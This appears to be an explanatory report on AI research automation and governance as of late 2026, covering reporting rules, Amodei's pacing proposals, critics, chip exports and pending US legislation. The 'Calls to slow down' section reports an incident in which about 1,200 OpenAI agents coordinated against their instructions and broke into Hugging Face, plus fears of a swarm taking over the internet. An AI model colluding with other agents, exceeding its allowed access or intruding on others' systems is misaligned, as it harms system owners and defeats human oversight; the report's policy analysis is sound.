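**Visibility.** Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' use of new models in their own research or don't specify what companies should measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms improve. Companies could also report how they decide to use AI systems more widely and what has gone wrong. Figures on research spending would help narrow the estimates of r and the range of likely takeoff speeds. Outside auditors could work within the companies, much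 as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Governments could steer AI development by making further progress conditional on safety measures, or by limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They would need ways to check compliance, and plans with data-centre operators for pausing particular research jobs. They could also pay for work that companies do too little of, such as safety research or treatments for neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share reports of AI incidents, negotiate agreements and rehearse a crisis in war games. Chan and colleagues recognise that such powers are open to abuse. A badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

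**Adaptation.** AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time, so defences like vaccines need to be in place before the danger arises. Governments also need emergency plans, safe ways to use AI in their own work, and legal limits on that use to prevent anyone from seizing power with AI.

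Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This approach suits the uncertainty about timing, because a government could pass a law now that takes effect only when automation reaches a stated level. That level would have to be fairly low, because clear proof of an explosion could come too late to act on.

The table adds some of Forethought's examples of measures that depend on the date.

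| Measure | Most useful if the threshold is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on research automation | Early or late | It shows how close companies are |
| Protecting model weights | Early or late | Nobody can take back a stolen model |
| Emergency plans and war games | Early or late | They are cheap and quick to prepare |
| Detailed safety plans using existing techniques | Early | There is no time to develop new ones |
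| Investing in today's leading AI companies | Early | Others may overtake them later |
| Recruiting school and university students | Late | They need years of training |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Late | They need years to reach senior office |
| Building a safety research community in China | Late | It takes a long time, and China is more likely to lead |

### Calls to slow down

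Limits on training or using new models also affect when AI reaches the threshold, so the date is partly a choice. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was a July incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

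He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

He doesn't want a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also thinks that developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes legislation with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

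1. Companies assess the risks of training advanced models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
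5. Companies may take capabilities past set limits only if their safety and security measures have improved to match.

The fourth rule directly slows the feedback loop. If a company needs three months to build each model, a 90-day wait doubles the time before one model's improvements can help with the next. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would add only about 15%. Neither would stop research, since the company could keep using its previous model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei also calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

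Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They disagree with Amodei partly about how hard it is to make AI share human aims. Pacing is enough if a year or two of extra work would solve the problem, but if nobody knows how long it would take, a fixed waiting period could end with the problem still unsolved.

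Other critics also find Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by staying near the front, where it hopes to set an example, and that the example is still woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Common Dreams also reports warnings from employees across the industry who fear the newest models are already becoming too powerful to control.

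On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued instead for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Such a limit would affect the takeoff more than the date of the threshold.

A slowdown could also make the eventual takeoff faster if companies kept adding chips in the meantime. A year's delay is therefore most valuable if researchers spend it on safety and security. Limits on computing power would reduce the risk of a sudden catch-up, but they would be harder to agree on.

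### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying he didn't want to give up America's edge over China. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

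The leading companies have an interest in a rule that slows everyone equally, because it preserves their positions. Amodei presents it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial edge. But this interest doesn't make the dangers he describes any less real, and a company that delays alone risks falling behind.

Competition with China is the more serious objection, because a slowdown by American companies alone would use up part of their lead. Amodei wants to preserve that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely, and protecting model weights from theft. This would give American companies more room to be careful.

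The Trump administration has not consistently protected that lead. After months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, if America can't slow down because China might catch up, it is hard to argue that it can safely sell China chips that would help it do so.

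### Government action since November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. This makes legislation more likely, but Trump remains president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

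| Action | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Requires security reviews before companies deploy powerful models | Introduced on 10 November |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | In draft |
| Chip limits in the annual defence bill | Restrict exports and remote access | Under negotiation, with support from both parties' House leaders |
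| Commerce Department rule | Addresses a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad | Interim rule issued on 16 November |
| White House accord with AI companies | Sets up auditors and internal controls | Voluntary, with dates agreed on 3 December |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing the visibility that Chan and colleagues want. The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That would be stricter than Trump's June order, which set up only voluntary access. But the review is not designed to detect how much of a company's research is done by AI, and a company could cross the threshold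 with a model it never releases.

The accord will take effect sooner than any new law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates are early enough to matter even in the 2027 scenario if the companies keep to the agreement, which nobody can enforce.

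House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess why AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on how to respond. This is a small version of the emergency planning that Chan and colleagues recommend, and it could help whether the threshold is reached early or late.

Limits on data centres would matter mostly in the late scenario. In June, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing new construction until Congress passed safeguards, but her bill has not become law. In NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), Praveen Agrawal, head of the bank OakNorth's India business, argues that capacity already under construction should keep new models on schedule through 2028. If he is right, a pause would do little to delay a threshold in 2027, but it could leave companies with fewer chips, and so fewer automated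 researchers, if the threshold came in the 2030s.
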